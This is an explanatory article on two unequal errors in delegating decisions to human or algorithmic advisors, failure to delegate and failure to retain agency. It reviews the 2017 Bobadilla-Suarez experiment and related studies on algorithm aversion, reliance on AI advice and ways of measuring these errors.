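# Failure to delegate and failure to retain agency: unequal errors in handing decisions to human and algorithmic advisors

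## What are the two errors?

A person with savings to invest can pick a fund herself or let a financial advisor or a computer program pick one. Handing a decision to another person or to an algorithm is *delegation*, and people usually delegate before they see what the advisor will choose. Making the decision oneself when delegation was possible is *retaining agency*. Patients face the same choice with doctors, and clients with lawyers. Economists and psychologists have studied how well people make this choice, mostly by giving them small paid tasks and offering them an advisor.

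An adviser may know more than the investor and will save her time. He may also know less, misunderstand what she wants, or look after his own interests. So the investor is better off handing over some decisions and keeping others. She may hand over or keep either kind, which gives four cases.

| | Better kept | Better handed over |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | Correct: agency retained | **Failure to delegate** |
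| **Handed over** | **Failure to retain agency** | Correct: decision delegated |

A *failure to delegate* is a decision that a person keeps when it would be better to hand it over, as when the investor chooses her own fund although the adviser was likely to choose a better one. A *failure to retain agency* is a decision that a person hands over when it would be better to keep it. The names come from *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), which reports an experiment with computer algorithms as the advisors. Participants kept almost half of the decisions that were better handed over, but handed over only about one in twenty of those that were better kept, so the rate of the first error was roughly nine times that of the second.

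The *optimal-delegation benchmark* is the rule for sorting decisions into the two columns. It usually compares a person's expected payoff from deciding for herself, which is what she would earn on average, with her expected payoff from delegating, after any fee. Suppose the investor's own picks would earn her £500 a year. If the adviser's picks would leave her with £600 after his fee, the decision belongs in the right-hand column; if they would leave her with £450, it belongs in the left. The comparison uses what she could expect beforehand, so a sensible delegation is not an error just because the adviser's fund has a bad year.

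"Error" here means only a departure from the benchmark. Some people enjoy choosing investments and others find it a chore, but a comparison of payoffs doesn't account for either feeling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues put the word in quotation marks.

Two further quantities describe how strongly a person leans towards keeping decisions. The *indifference point* is the advisor's expected payoff at which she delegates half the time. An investor who followed the benchmark exactly would have an indifference point of £500. One whose indifference point is £620 is willing to give up £120 a year in expected earnings to choose the fund herself, and this £120 is her *control premium*. Someone who would rather not make the decision would have an indifference point below £500 and a negative premium.

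Each error can occur in only one column of the table, so an investor can avoid failure to delegate by always delegating, or avoid failure to retain agency by never delegating. A low rate of one error is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless the other rate is low too.

### Oneself, another person or an algorithm

The investor may choose between herself and an algorithm, between herself and another person, or between another person and an algorithm. Discussions of trust in algorithms often treat these three choices as one, but experimenters have studied each of them. In the 2017 experiment, the participant either picked one of two shapes on a screen or let an algorithm pick. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2025) had people solve tasks and then choose, among other options, whether their own answer or a partner's would determine their pay. In *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), participants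 compared algorithmic and human decision-makers in financial and romantic settings.

The two errors can arise only when one of the options is to decide for oneself. Someone choosing between a human advisor and a program has already given up the decision, so the top row of the table does not apply to her. She can still choose the worse advisor, but that is a different error. Her choice shows which kind of advisor she prefers, but not whether she would have delegated the decision if she could have kept it.

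A choice between a person and an algorithm is an imperfect measure even of preference. Patients who follow a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's may dislike computers, or they may think, perhaps correctly, that the doctor is more accurate. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that a fair comparison needs human and algorithmic advice of similar quality. In their experiments, they gave people the same numerical advice and changed only the description of its source.

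*Algorithm aversion*, the best-known term in the field, covers more than one of these choices. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave that name to the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In several of their studies, participants predicted how well business-school students had done and decided whether human forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their own bonus. The human forecaster was the participant in all but one of the studies, and another participant in the remaining one. The term thus means preferring a human's judgment, one's own or somebody else's, to that of an algorithm that is at least as good. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, add "softer" forms, in which people prefer human judgment in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better.

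This broad definition makes algorithm aversion hard to interpret. An investor who turns down a superior program and picks her own fund shows both algorithm aversion and a failure to delegate. But she might have turned down a human advisor with the same record just as quickly, in which case she would be objecting to giving up the decision rather than to the advisor being a program. Logg and colleagues point out that a comparison between oneself and an algorithm cannot separate too little trust in algorithms from too much trust in oneself.

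In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Reluctance to delegate to either agent suggests a general dislike of delegating, while a difference between the two suggests a preference for one kind of advisor.

### Handing over a decision and taking advice

The investor can also ask the program for advice, see which fund it recommends, and make the final decision herself. Researchers call it *under-reliance* when a person rejects correct advice and *over-reliance* when she accepts wrong advice. Under-reliance is the counterpart of a failure to delegate, because in both the person stays with her own judgment when the advisor's was better. Over-reliance is the counterpart of a failure to retain agency.

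In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament that included both situations. Teams of experienced trivia players drafted AI systems as teammates. On some questions, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer for the whole team, and the players could prevent this only by muting it in advance. On others, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw the AI systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Muted systems still made suggestions on the second type of question, so a team could stop an AI from answering on its behalf and still use its suggestions.

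Researchers do not always use these terms in the same way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found competing definitions of over-reliance. Under the traditional definition, anyone who ends up following wrong advice has over-relied. A newer definition counts only people who had the right answer before they saw the advice and then abandoned it. For example, an investor who already favoured a poor fund when the program recommended it over-relied under the traditional definition but not under the newer one, because the advice did not change her choice. Gor and colleagues use the newer definition for advice, but they also write of "over-reliance" when a team mutes a failing AI too late, which is a failure to retain agency as defined above.

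Results about advice do not automatically apply to delegation, partly because the standard of correctness differs. If a free program picks the better of two funds nine times in ten and an investor manages six in ten, she is correct to delegate to it, even on an occasion when it picks the worse fund. But if she had seen that same pick as advice and accepted it, a researcher would have recorded over-reliance. Conversely, someone who rejects a tip from a program that is usually wrong has under-relied if the tip turns out to be right, however good her reasons were.

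Delegating in advance and taking advice also call for different skills, and a person may be good at one and poor at the other. To delegate in advance, she has to judge the advisor's general record against her own. When she takes advice, she can compare a particular answer with her own and perhaps check it against a stated reason. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the person can form her own prediction and that she consults the AI's recommendation before deciding. Its measure therefore does not apply to someone who has delegated in advance, because she has consulted no recommendation.

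Raees and Papangelis note that all the approaches they review expect the human to make the final decision. An investor can accept every recommendation she receives and still make every decision herself. A strong wish to be the one who decides could therefore produce many failures to delegate and no under-reliance. But having the final say does not prevent her from being influenced. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI suggestions can affect what people write and the opinions they express even when they retain final approval.

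Advice also allows a middle course that delegation, in its usual experimental form, does not. Logg and colleagues measure this with the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, sees advice of 170 and moves to 155, the weight on the advice is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. Ignoring the advice gives 0%, and adopting it outright gives 100%. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. It is a difference in how people respond to two outside sources after seeing the advice, so the same person can show algorithm appreciation and still fail to delegate. An investor may listen more closely to a program than to a human adviser and still insist on choosing the fund herself.

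The line between delegating and taking advice is not always sharp, because people who have delegated can sometimes *override* the algorithm, replacing its recommendation or action with their own decision. In a pricing experiment by Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), participants represented competing firms. In one version, they could hand their pricing to an algorithm at the start of each run of rounds. In another, the algorithm recommended prices and they could override it. Outside the laboratory, a person may let a program manage her savings, check it every month and take back control if she dislikes the results. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues that delegation is rarely a single decision at the start or end of a task, and that delegating a lot and intervening promptly may be better oversight than delegating little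 and never inspecting the result. In such cases, one has to ask at each point where control could change hands whether it was better to keep the decision or hand it over.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without adequate checking. It can cause over-reliance, but the two are not the same, because a person can also check wrong advice carefully and still be deceived into accepting it.

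In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, Parasuraman and Riley drew an older distinction in 1997 between *disuse*, neglecting automation that would help, and *misuse*, relying on automation when one should not. Paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers are an example of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused automation when they did not intervene after their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Both terms apply whether or not the operator saw the machine's output first, so disuse includes both failure to delegate and under-reliance, and misuse includes both failure to retain agency and over-reliance.

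## What did the experiment that named the errors find, and has it held up?

Counting the two errors exactly requires knowing what each person would earn by deciding alone, so Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used a task that nobody could be good at. They recruited 54 people through a University College London website and analysed the 50 who finished. The average age was 25.

In the first part of the session, participants chose between two coloured shapes on each trial, in two blocks of 60 trials. On gain trials, the better shape paid £10 and the worse one paid nothing. On loss trials, the better shape cost nothing and the worse one cost £10. Participants were instructed to discover what rules, if any, made some shapes better than others, but the outcomes were random and every participant got the better one half the time. Someone who kept choosing for herself could therefore expect to make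 £5 on a gain trial and lose £5 on a loss trial.

The second part again had 60 gain trials and 60 loss trials, with new shapes. Each trial now came with a different advisor, whose success rate and fee appeared on screen with the two shapes. The participant either picked a shape or let the advisor pick. Success rates ran from 0% to 100% and averaged 71.83%, while fees ran from £0 to £10 and averaged £3.44. The advisor was worth more than the participant's own choice on half the trials and less on the other half, so a participant who followed the benchmark would have delegated 50% of the time. Participants did not see any outcomes during this part. At the end, the experimenters drew ten of these trials at random and added their average outcome to a payment of £7.

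Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues told participants, truthfully, that all the advisors were algorithms, and explained that the algorithms' choices came from a pool of past decisions. The experiment included no human advisor, so it cannot show whether people would have delegated more readily to a person.

### The two error rates and the control premium

Participants delegated on 28.57% of gain trials and 29.27% of loss trials. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues reported a failure-to-delegate rate of 47.33% for gains and 48.07% for losses, and a failure-to-retain-agency rate of 5.2% for gains and 5.13% for losses. In each block, the average participant wrongly kept about 14 of the 30 decisions that were better delegated, and wrongly delegated one or two of the 30 that were better kept.

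The first pair of percentages seems to contain a small mistake. Elsewhere, the paper reports that when delegating was better, participants delegated on 51.93% of gain trials and 53.4% of loss trials. They therefore failed to delegate on 48.07% and 46.6% of those trials, and only these figures agree with the overall delegation rates. Their average is 47.33%, so the paper probably gives the average in place of the gain figure and the gain figure in place of the loss figure. The ratio is about nine to one with either set of figures.

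Compared with optimal delegation, participants earned £0.71 less per gain trial and lost £0.68 more per loss trial. On gain trials, their average indifference point was £8.15 instead of the benchmark £5, a control premium of £3.15. On loss trials it was −£0.82, so an average participant would accept an expected loss of £5 from her own choice unless an advisor could cut it to £0.82, a premium of £4.18.

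The loss premium is the less reliable of the two. Advisors on loss trials were worth between −£10 and £0. The indifference points average −£0.82 with a reported standard deviation of £7.23, which is only possible if the statistical model placed some participants' points outside that range. This probably happened because those participants hardly ever delegated.

No measure differed significantly between gains and losses. For the delegation rate, the data were 5.64 times as probable if the rate was the same in both blocks as if it differed. Participants did not delegate significantly more often when facing potential losses, even though all of them said that the gain block made them happier. One might have expected them to delegate more in the loss block to avoid blaming themselves for a bad outcome.

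### Overconfidence, risk and awareness

Some participants may have kept decisions because they thought they were good at the task. At the end of the session, participants estimated on average that they had chosen the correct shape 56.68% of the time, a little above the true 50%. Someone who believes this expects £5.67 from a gain trial and, given that belief, is right to turn down an advisor worth £5.40.

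Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore sorted the trials again, using each participant's own estimate in place of 50%.

| | Gains, true accuracy | Gains, own estimate | Losses, true accuracy | Losses, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to delegate | 47.33% | 44.07% | 48.07% | 42.27% |
| Failure to retain agency | 5.2% | 8.73% | 5.13% | 7.87% |
| Control premium | £3.15 | £2.50 | £4.18 | £3.53 |

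The adjustment matters more for the error rates than for the premium. After it, failure to delegate is about five times as frequent as failure to retain agency, down from about nine times. The premium falls by 65p in each block, so overconfidence accounts for about a fifth of the premium on gain trials and less on loss trials.

The paper's formula for this second sorting subtracts the advisor's fee from what the participant expects to earn alone, although a participant who chooses for herself pays no fee. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because subtracting the fee there would have made delegation look right on more trials. That should have raised the rate of failure to delegate and lowered the rate of failure to retain agency, but both rates moved the opposite way.

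A single estimate of accuracy can also hide variation between trials. Participants saw the shapes before they decided whether to delegate. A person who thinks she is right 57% of the time may feel almost sure about one pair and have no idea about the next. If she keeps the decisions she feels sure about, some of her failures to delegate are reasonable given what she believed at the time.

Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the result. On gain trials, an advisor worth more than £5 had to be right more than half the time, so delegating was usually safer as well as more profitable. The researchers also used a separate gambling task to estimate how much each participant disliked risk and losses, and neither estimate predicted delegation.

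Participants seem to have had a fair idea of how well they were delegating. They chose correctly between keeping and delegating on about 74% of trials, and their estimates of this percentage did not differ significantly from the truth. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were losing money by keeping control. The evidence for that is indirect, because a participant can know that she got a quarter of these choices wrong without knowing that nearly all her mistakes were failures to delegate. Individual participants' estimates were also only loosely related to their actual performance. When the researchers defined a correct choice by each participant's own estimate of her accuracy, perceived and actual performance correlated at 0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains, and the correlation for gains narrowly missed significance.

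### Two formulas for the advisor's value

The benchmark depends on what each advisor was worth, and the paper contains two incompatible ways of calculating it. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, participants paid the fee only if they delegated and the advisor then picked the correct shape. For an advisor with accuracy *a* and fee *f*, the value on a gain trial should then be:

value if the fee is due only for a correct choice = *a* × (£10 − *f*)

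But the paper's worked example, an advisor who is right 90% of the time and charges £5, deducts the fee in full:

value if the fee is always due = £10 × *a* − *f*

The example uses the second formula, which gives £4, while the first would give £4.50. Both are below £5, so the participant should keep that decision either way. On loss trials, both formulas give values £10 lower, and comparing them with −£5 leads to the same decision.

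The researchers probably calculated an advisor's value with the fee due only for a correct choice, since the reported averages don't fit a fee that was always due. The paper gives the average value of the advisors as £5. If the fee was always due, the average would be £10 × 0.7183 − £3.44, or £3.74, however the experimenters paired success rates with fees. If the fee was due only for a correct choice, the average depends on the pairing. It is 0.7183 × (£10 − £3.44), or £4.71, when accuracy and fee are unrelated, and it reaches £5 when the more accurate advisors tend to charge somewhat less (a correlation of about −0.34).

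On some trials, whether the participant should delegate depends on which formula is used. By the first formula, an advisor who is right 80% of the time and charges £3.50 is worth 0.8 × £6.50, or £5.20, so the participant should delegate. By the second, the same advisor is worth £8 − £3.50, or £4.50, so she should choose for herself. A participant who followed the worked example would have kept the decision, and the researchers would have counted that as a failure to delegate.

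Such a misunderstanding could have produced only a small part of the imbalance. A participant who wrongly believed that the fee was always due, but otherwise maximised her earnings, would still have delegated on every gain trial where the advisor was really worth more than about £5.63. The misunderstanding therefore accounts for at most 63p of the £3.15 premium. It could have affected the error rates more if many of the advisors were worth between £5 and £5.63, which only a count of the individual trials would show.

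### What one small experiment leaves open

Fifty mostly young volunteers are enough to establish a gap between 48% and 5%, but not to estimate the premium precisely or show how it varies in the population. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect the value of choosing to differ between people, cultures and situations.

Participants also had less at stake than the amounts on the screen suggest. Only ten of the 120 trials counted, each for a tenth of the bonus. Giving up £3.15 of expected value on one trial therefore cost about 2.6p in expected pay, and all of a participant's errors together cost about 70p. People who insist on choosing when it costs them so little might not do so when real savings are involved. Delegating also saved little work, since picking a shape took one decision and a participant who delegated had to wait about two seconds for the advisor to choose.

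The task itself may have made participants doubt the advisors. A participant who had correctly concluded that no rule governed the shapes could well have wondered how an algorithm could be right 90% of the time, and she couldn't check because she saw no outcomes in the second part. An investor can see the returns her adviser earns for her and change her mind. The experiment does not show whether participants would have delegated more after seeing how much they had lost by keeping control.

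Finally, the benchmark counts only money, and so leaves out any pleasure that participants took in picking shapes.

### The 2016 draft

*The Intrinsic Value of Control*, a preliminary draft by Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2016), had already reported the same imbalance in two smaller experiments. The task was nearly the same, but the experimenters misled participants in two ways. They let participants believe that rules governed the shapes, and they described the advisors as people who had taken part earlier, although a computer program had created them. The 2017 experiment corrected both problems.

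| | First draft experiment | Second draft experiment | 2017 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 26 | 25 | 50 |
| Description of the advisors | Earlier participants (untrue) | Earlier participants (untrue) | Algorithms (true) |
| Shapes visible before the decision to delegate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to delegate, gains / losses | 41.92% / 43.2% | 55.06% / 56.94% | 47.33% / 48.07% |
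| Failure to retain agency, gains / losses | 2.82% / 2.94% | 5.74% / 6.26% | 5.2% / 5.13% |
| Control premium, gains / losses | £2.53 / £2.85 | £4.00 / £3.45 | £3.15 / £4.18 |

How much the draft adds depends on whether its two experiments and the 2017 study used different people. There were probably three samples, all recruited in the same way by the same laboratory. The researchers describe the draft's two groups as separately recruited. One had 12 women and an age range of 18 to 34, and the other had 13 women and an age range of 19 to 50. The two groups therefore cannot have been identical, though the researchers do not state that nobody took part in both. The 2017 sample cannot be the two draft groups combined, because it had 33 women and at least one person aged 61, while the draft groups had 25 women in total and nobody over 50.

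The first draft experiment eases two of the doubts about the 2017 result. Participants decided whether to delegate before they saw the shapes, so they could not have been keeping the pairs they felt sure about for themselves. They were also not overconfident on average, estimating their own accuracy at 49.88%. They still failed to delegate on more than 40% of the trials where they should have, and failed to retain agency on fewer than 3%. Failure to delegate was more common in the second draft experiment, where the shapes were visible and people estimated their accuracy at 57.8%. Seeing the choice may make people keener to make it themselves, but with about 25 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

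Participants in the draft believed that their advisors were human, so the imbalance does not seem to be specific to algorithms. But the draft and the 2017 paper are a poor basis for comparing human and algorithmic advisors, because participants were not randomly assigned to be told that their advisor was one or the other.

### Evidence from other researchers

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the 2017 experiment. Other researchers have confirmed the broader claim that people will give up money to keep control of a decision. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in which participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own beliefs about who would be right, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time.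 This tendency to keep control was much weaker than in the shapes task. Bartling, Fehr and Herz had also found, with a different design, that people value the right to decide beyond what it earns them. FORRT's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of that study, by Buffat and colleagues in 2023, and classes it as successful. *The Delegation of Decision Rights* (2016) tested a workplace version with human subordinates and found that superiors delegated less often than economic theory predicted.

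The finding that gains and losses make no difference has weaker support. In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann also found that people value decision rights for their own sake, but that this value depended on the stakes, the risk and whether the decision concerned gains or losses.

TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of experiments on choices between lotteries, reports that most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised expected value. Clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to choose what they would want, based on their earlier choices. This does not directly contradict the 2017 figures, because it measures how many people were willing to delegate rather than how often they made errors. It does show that reluctance to delegate to an algorithm is not universal, even in an abstract task played for money.

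### An advisor or a delegate in negotiation

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) offered people help from a modern AI system in a more demanding task. They put 243 participants into groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined it. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. As an "advisor", the AI recommended a move the player could accept or change. As a "coach", it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a "delegate", it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help.

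Afterwards, 44.0% of participants said they would choose the advisor if they played again, 19.3% the delegate, 15.2% the coach and 21.4% none of them. Yet the estimated gains from trade were largest with the delegate. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a share of the maximum possible. Groups without AI reached 53.7%, and access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor.

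These differences are less certain than they look. The delegate's effect was significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The groups without AI came from an earlier study, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. The AI also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players with an advisor less time to read and judge its recommendation and may have worsened their results.

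Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to players changing the AI's suggestions in the other games. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29.4% of the time, and made the trade smaller more often than larger. But this explains only part of the advantage, because accepted offers made with AI help created about as much value in advisor games (3.20 per trade) as in delegate games (3.29). The difference was larger for offers players made without help, which created 2.68 per trade in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games.

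The survey answers resemble the 2017 result in that many people wanted help but also wanted to make the final decision. Players' behavior in the game showed a weaker preference for keeping control. They let the delegate make 48.5% of their proposals when it was available, not far below the 54.9% for which they used the advisor. Players were not told in the instructions that the AI outperformed human players, whereas the 2017 participants saw every advisor's success rate.

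Keeping a turn may not have been an error. In delegate games, players who never used the AI for a proposal earned slightly more than those who did (0.218 against 0.201 on the researchers' scale), though Zhu and colleagues caution that stronger bargainers may have preferred to make their own proposals. A player who refused to delegate may have reduced her group's payoffs, but the optimal-delegation benchmark compares her own payoffs, and the experiment does not show that she would have earned more by delegating.

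## How are the errors counted, and when does the count mislead?

The count is easiest to follow in the shapes task because, unlike in the trading game, experimenters can calculate the value of keeping the decision and of delegating it on every trial.

### The count on ten trials

The researcher works out what each option was worth and marks each trial as better kept or better handed over. She then divides the number of errors of each kind by the number of trials on which a participant could have made that error.

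Suppose a participant picks the better shape half the time, so choosing for herself is worth £5 on a gain trial. She meets ten advisors, who charge a fee only when they choose correctly. An advisor who is right 80% of the time and charges £3 is therefore worth 0.8 × (£10 − £3), or £5.60.

| Advisor's accuracy | Fee | Value of delegating | Better to | Participant | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
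| 90% | £0 | £9.00 | Delegate | Delegates | |
| 100% | £2 | £8.00 | Delegate | Delegates | |
| 70% | £0 | £7.00 | Delegate | Delegates | |
| 80% | £3 | £5.60 | Delegate | Keeps | £0.60 |
| 60% | £1 | £5.40 | Delegate | Keeps | £0.40 |
| 65% | £2 | £5.20 | Delegate | Keeps | £0.20 |
| 90% | £5 | £4.50 | Keep | Keeps | |
| 80% | £5 | £4.00 | Keep | Keeps | |
| 50% | £4 | £3.00 | Keep | Keeps | |
| 40% | £5 | £2.00 | Keep | Delegates | £3.00 |

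The two error rates are:

failure-to-delegate rate = decisions wrongly kept ÷ decisions better handed over

failure-to-retain-agency rate = decisions wrongly handed over ÷ decisions better kept

The participant kept three of the six decisions she should have handed over, an error rate of 50%. She handed over one of the four she should have kept, a rate of 25%. An advisor worth exactly £5 would have counted towards neither rate, because either choice would have been correct.

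The raw number of errors depends heavily on which advisors the experimenter offers. Suppose the same participant meets ten new advisors, of whom two are worth more than £5 and eight are worth less, and errs at the same rates as before. She now wrongly hands over two decisions and wrongly keeps one, whereas before she wrongly kept three for every one she wrongly handed over, yet she is no more willing to delegate. The 2017 experiment had equal numbers of both kinds of trial, so the ratio is about nine to one whether it is calculated from raw errors or from error rates. In real work, an advisor may be better on nearly all cases or on very few, and raw totals are then a poor measure of whether people lean towards keeping decisions or delegating them.

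Her rates could also change. If she learns that most of the new advisors are poor, she may sensibly become more cautious about any advisor whose value is hard to judge.

The error rates also depend on how much better or worse the advisors are than the participant. The average indifference point on gain trials in 2017 was £8.15. Someone who applied that cut-off strictly would never fail to delegate if all the good advisors were worth £9, and would always fail to delegate if they were all worth £6. The failure rate of about 48% is therefore specific to those participants and those advisors, and an experimenter could raise or lower it with the same participants by changing the advisors. Indifference points are easier to compare between experiments if the stakes are similar.

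### A high threshold or noisy judgment

A participant may demand too much of an advisor before she delegates, which causes only failures to delegate. She may also misjudge what the advisors are worth, perhaps by overlooking a fee, which can cause both kinds of error. Psychologists separate the two problems with *signal detection theory*, which they use to study how people tell a faint signal from background noise.

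The theory assumes that the participant forms an impression on each trial of how good the advisor is compared with herself. The impression is partly random, and she delegates whenever it is above some cut-off. Her *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between her average impression of good advisors and her average impression of bad ones. Her *bias*, written *c*, is the distance of her cut-off from the midpoint between those averages, and a positive bias means that she leans towards keeping decisions. Both are in units of the standard deviation of her impressions:

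*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of trials she delegated among those where delegating was better, and *F* is the share she delegated among those where keeping the decision was better. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1.

The error rates that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues printed for the gain block imply that participants delegated on 52.67% of the trials where that was optimal and on 5.2% of those where it was not. The corresponding values of *z* are 0.067 and −1.626, so:

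*d′* = 0.067 + 1.626 ≈ 1.69

*c* = −½ × (0.067 − 1.626) ≈ 0.78

With the same sensitivity and no bias, participants would have made each error about 20% of the time. These numbers are calculated from the group averages and are not the paper's own results. If the true rate of correct delegation was 51.93%, as the paper's overall delegation figures suggest, sensitivity would be 1.67 and bias 0.79, but the unbiased error rate would still be about 20%.

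The calculation suggests that a bias towards keeping decisions explains why the errors were so lopsided but not why there were so many. Participants made the wrong choice on about 26% of gain trials. Without the bias, they would still have chosen wrongly on about 20%, because they would have wrongly delegated much more often.

That probably understates how well individual participants could tell the advisors apart. If one person delegates only to advisors worth more than £9 and another delegates to anyone worth more than £4, each is consistent, but their averaged choices look like those of one erratic person. Participants in 2017 did differ widely, with a standard deviation of £2.92 in their indifference points on gain trials. The formulas also assume that impressions of good and bad advisors follow normal curves of equal width, and a single pair of rates is not enough to test that assumption.

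### Frequency and cost

An error rate gives a missed gain of 20p the same weight as a loss of £3. In the ten-trial example, the three failures to delegate were near-ties and cost £1.20 in total, while the single failure to retain agency cost £3. The participant's more frequent error is keeping decisions she should delegate, but she would save more money by avoiding the one bad delegation.

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise the same objection to studies of AI advice that count only what people do. In their extreme example, a person and an AI are both useless at a task. The person earns the same whether she follows the AI or her own judgment, so it makes no sense to worry about whether she follows the AI too often.

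Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues do not say how much each kind of error cost, but their figures imply a limit. A failure to retain agency on a gain trial costs at most £5, which is what the participant gives up if the advisor is worth nothing. Participants made this error on 5.2% of half the trials, or 2.6% of all of them, so it cost them no more than 13p per trial. Their total loss was 71p per trial, so failures to delegate must account for at least 58p of it, or more than four-fifths.

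These failures occurred on about 24% of gain trials, so each one cost at least £2.40 on average, out of a possible £5, which means they were not mostly near-ties. The errors in the 2017 experiment were therefore unequal in money as well as in number, although the ratio could be as low as about four and a half to one.

If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the payoffs must include that difference before anyone can say where the cut-off should be.

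### Four benchmarks for one decision

Whether a decision counts as an error can also depend on the benchmark. The advisor in the earlier example is right 80% of the time, charges £3 and is worth £5.60. The participant might believe that she is right 60% of the time, keep the decision and happen to pick the better shape when the advisor would have picked the worse one.

| Benchmark | Value of keeping | Value of delegating | Verdict on keeping |
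|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | £5.00 | £5.60 | Failure to delegate |
| Believed ability | £6.00 | £5.60 | Correct |
| Hindsight | £10.00 | £0.00 | Correct |
| Best rule from the available information | £5.00 | £5.60 | Failure to delegate |

The first and last rows agree because participants had seen 120 outcomes in the first part of the session, half of them good. Anyone who kept a tally would have estimated her own accuracy at 50%. The two benchmarks differ when people cannot learn how good they are or how good the advisor is.

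Measuring errors against believed ability helps show why people err. Sorting the 2017 gain trials by each participant's own estimate of her accuracy lowers the bias from 0.78 to 0.60, again calculated from group averages. But by this benchmark, a person who is convinced she is always right never fails to delegate, however much money her confidence loses her.

Hindsight is the most misleading of the four. In the earlier example, a free program picks the better fund nine times in ten and the investor manages six in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the program is right where she would have been wrong on 36% of occasions, she would have been right where the program is wrong on 6%, and it makes no difference who decides on the other 58%. If she always delegates, she does so on every occasion in the 6%, so her failure-to-retain-agency rate in hindsight is 100%, although she has never made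 a bad decision about delegating.

When an advisor is stronger on some cases than on others, a better standard is the best rule that someone could actually have followed. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for such a rule at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where the AI hands decisions to people. An AI system and paid human raters each judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the raters' majority vote was correct for 80.6%. Someone who knew only these averages would have let the AI judge every sentence.

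But the researchers also measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and recording the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the humans 71.3%. Handing those sentences to the humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

With hindsight, the researchers could have given each sentence to whichever side was right about it, and erred only where both were wrong. If the two sides' mistakes were unrelated, accuracy would then have been almost 98%. The gap between 98% and 89.3% does not show that the researchers delegated badly, because they could not have known in advance which side would be right.

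Even the best available rule may do slightly worse on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose its cut-off, 0.62, from among those that worked best on these same sentences. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, which suggests that the gain was not due to a lucky choice. The human raters also got better with practice, so a rule that suits new raters may give them too few sentences once they have improved.

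### Measures for advice already seen

When people see advice before they decide, researchers usually ask how they responded to good and bad advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios for this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as her first.

relative AI reliance = times she switched to correct advice ÷ times she was wrong at first and the advice was right

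relative self-reliance = times she kept a correct answer ÷ times she was right at first and the advice was wrong

If a person's relative AI reliance is 70%, she under-relied on the AI in the other 30% of cases where under-reliance was possible. Similarly, her rate of over-reliance is 100% minus her relative self-reliance. As with the two delegation errors, each ratio has its own denominator, and a person who always follows the AI will score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

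Schemmer and colleagues leave out questions on which a participant's first answer matches the advice, because if she keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. They also treat 100% on both ratios as a theoretical goal, because some of an AI's mistakes follow no pattern a person could spot.

Their experiment shows why the denominators matter. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was right about 86% of such reviews. But they chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. A raw count of wrongly accepted advice would partly reflect this choice, while relative self-reliance is a share of the cases where a participant was right and the AI was wrong.

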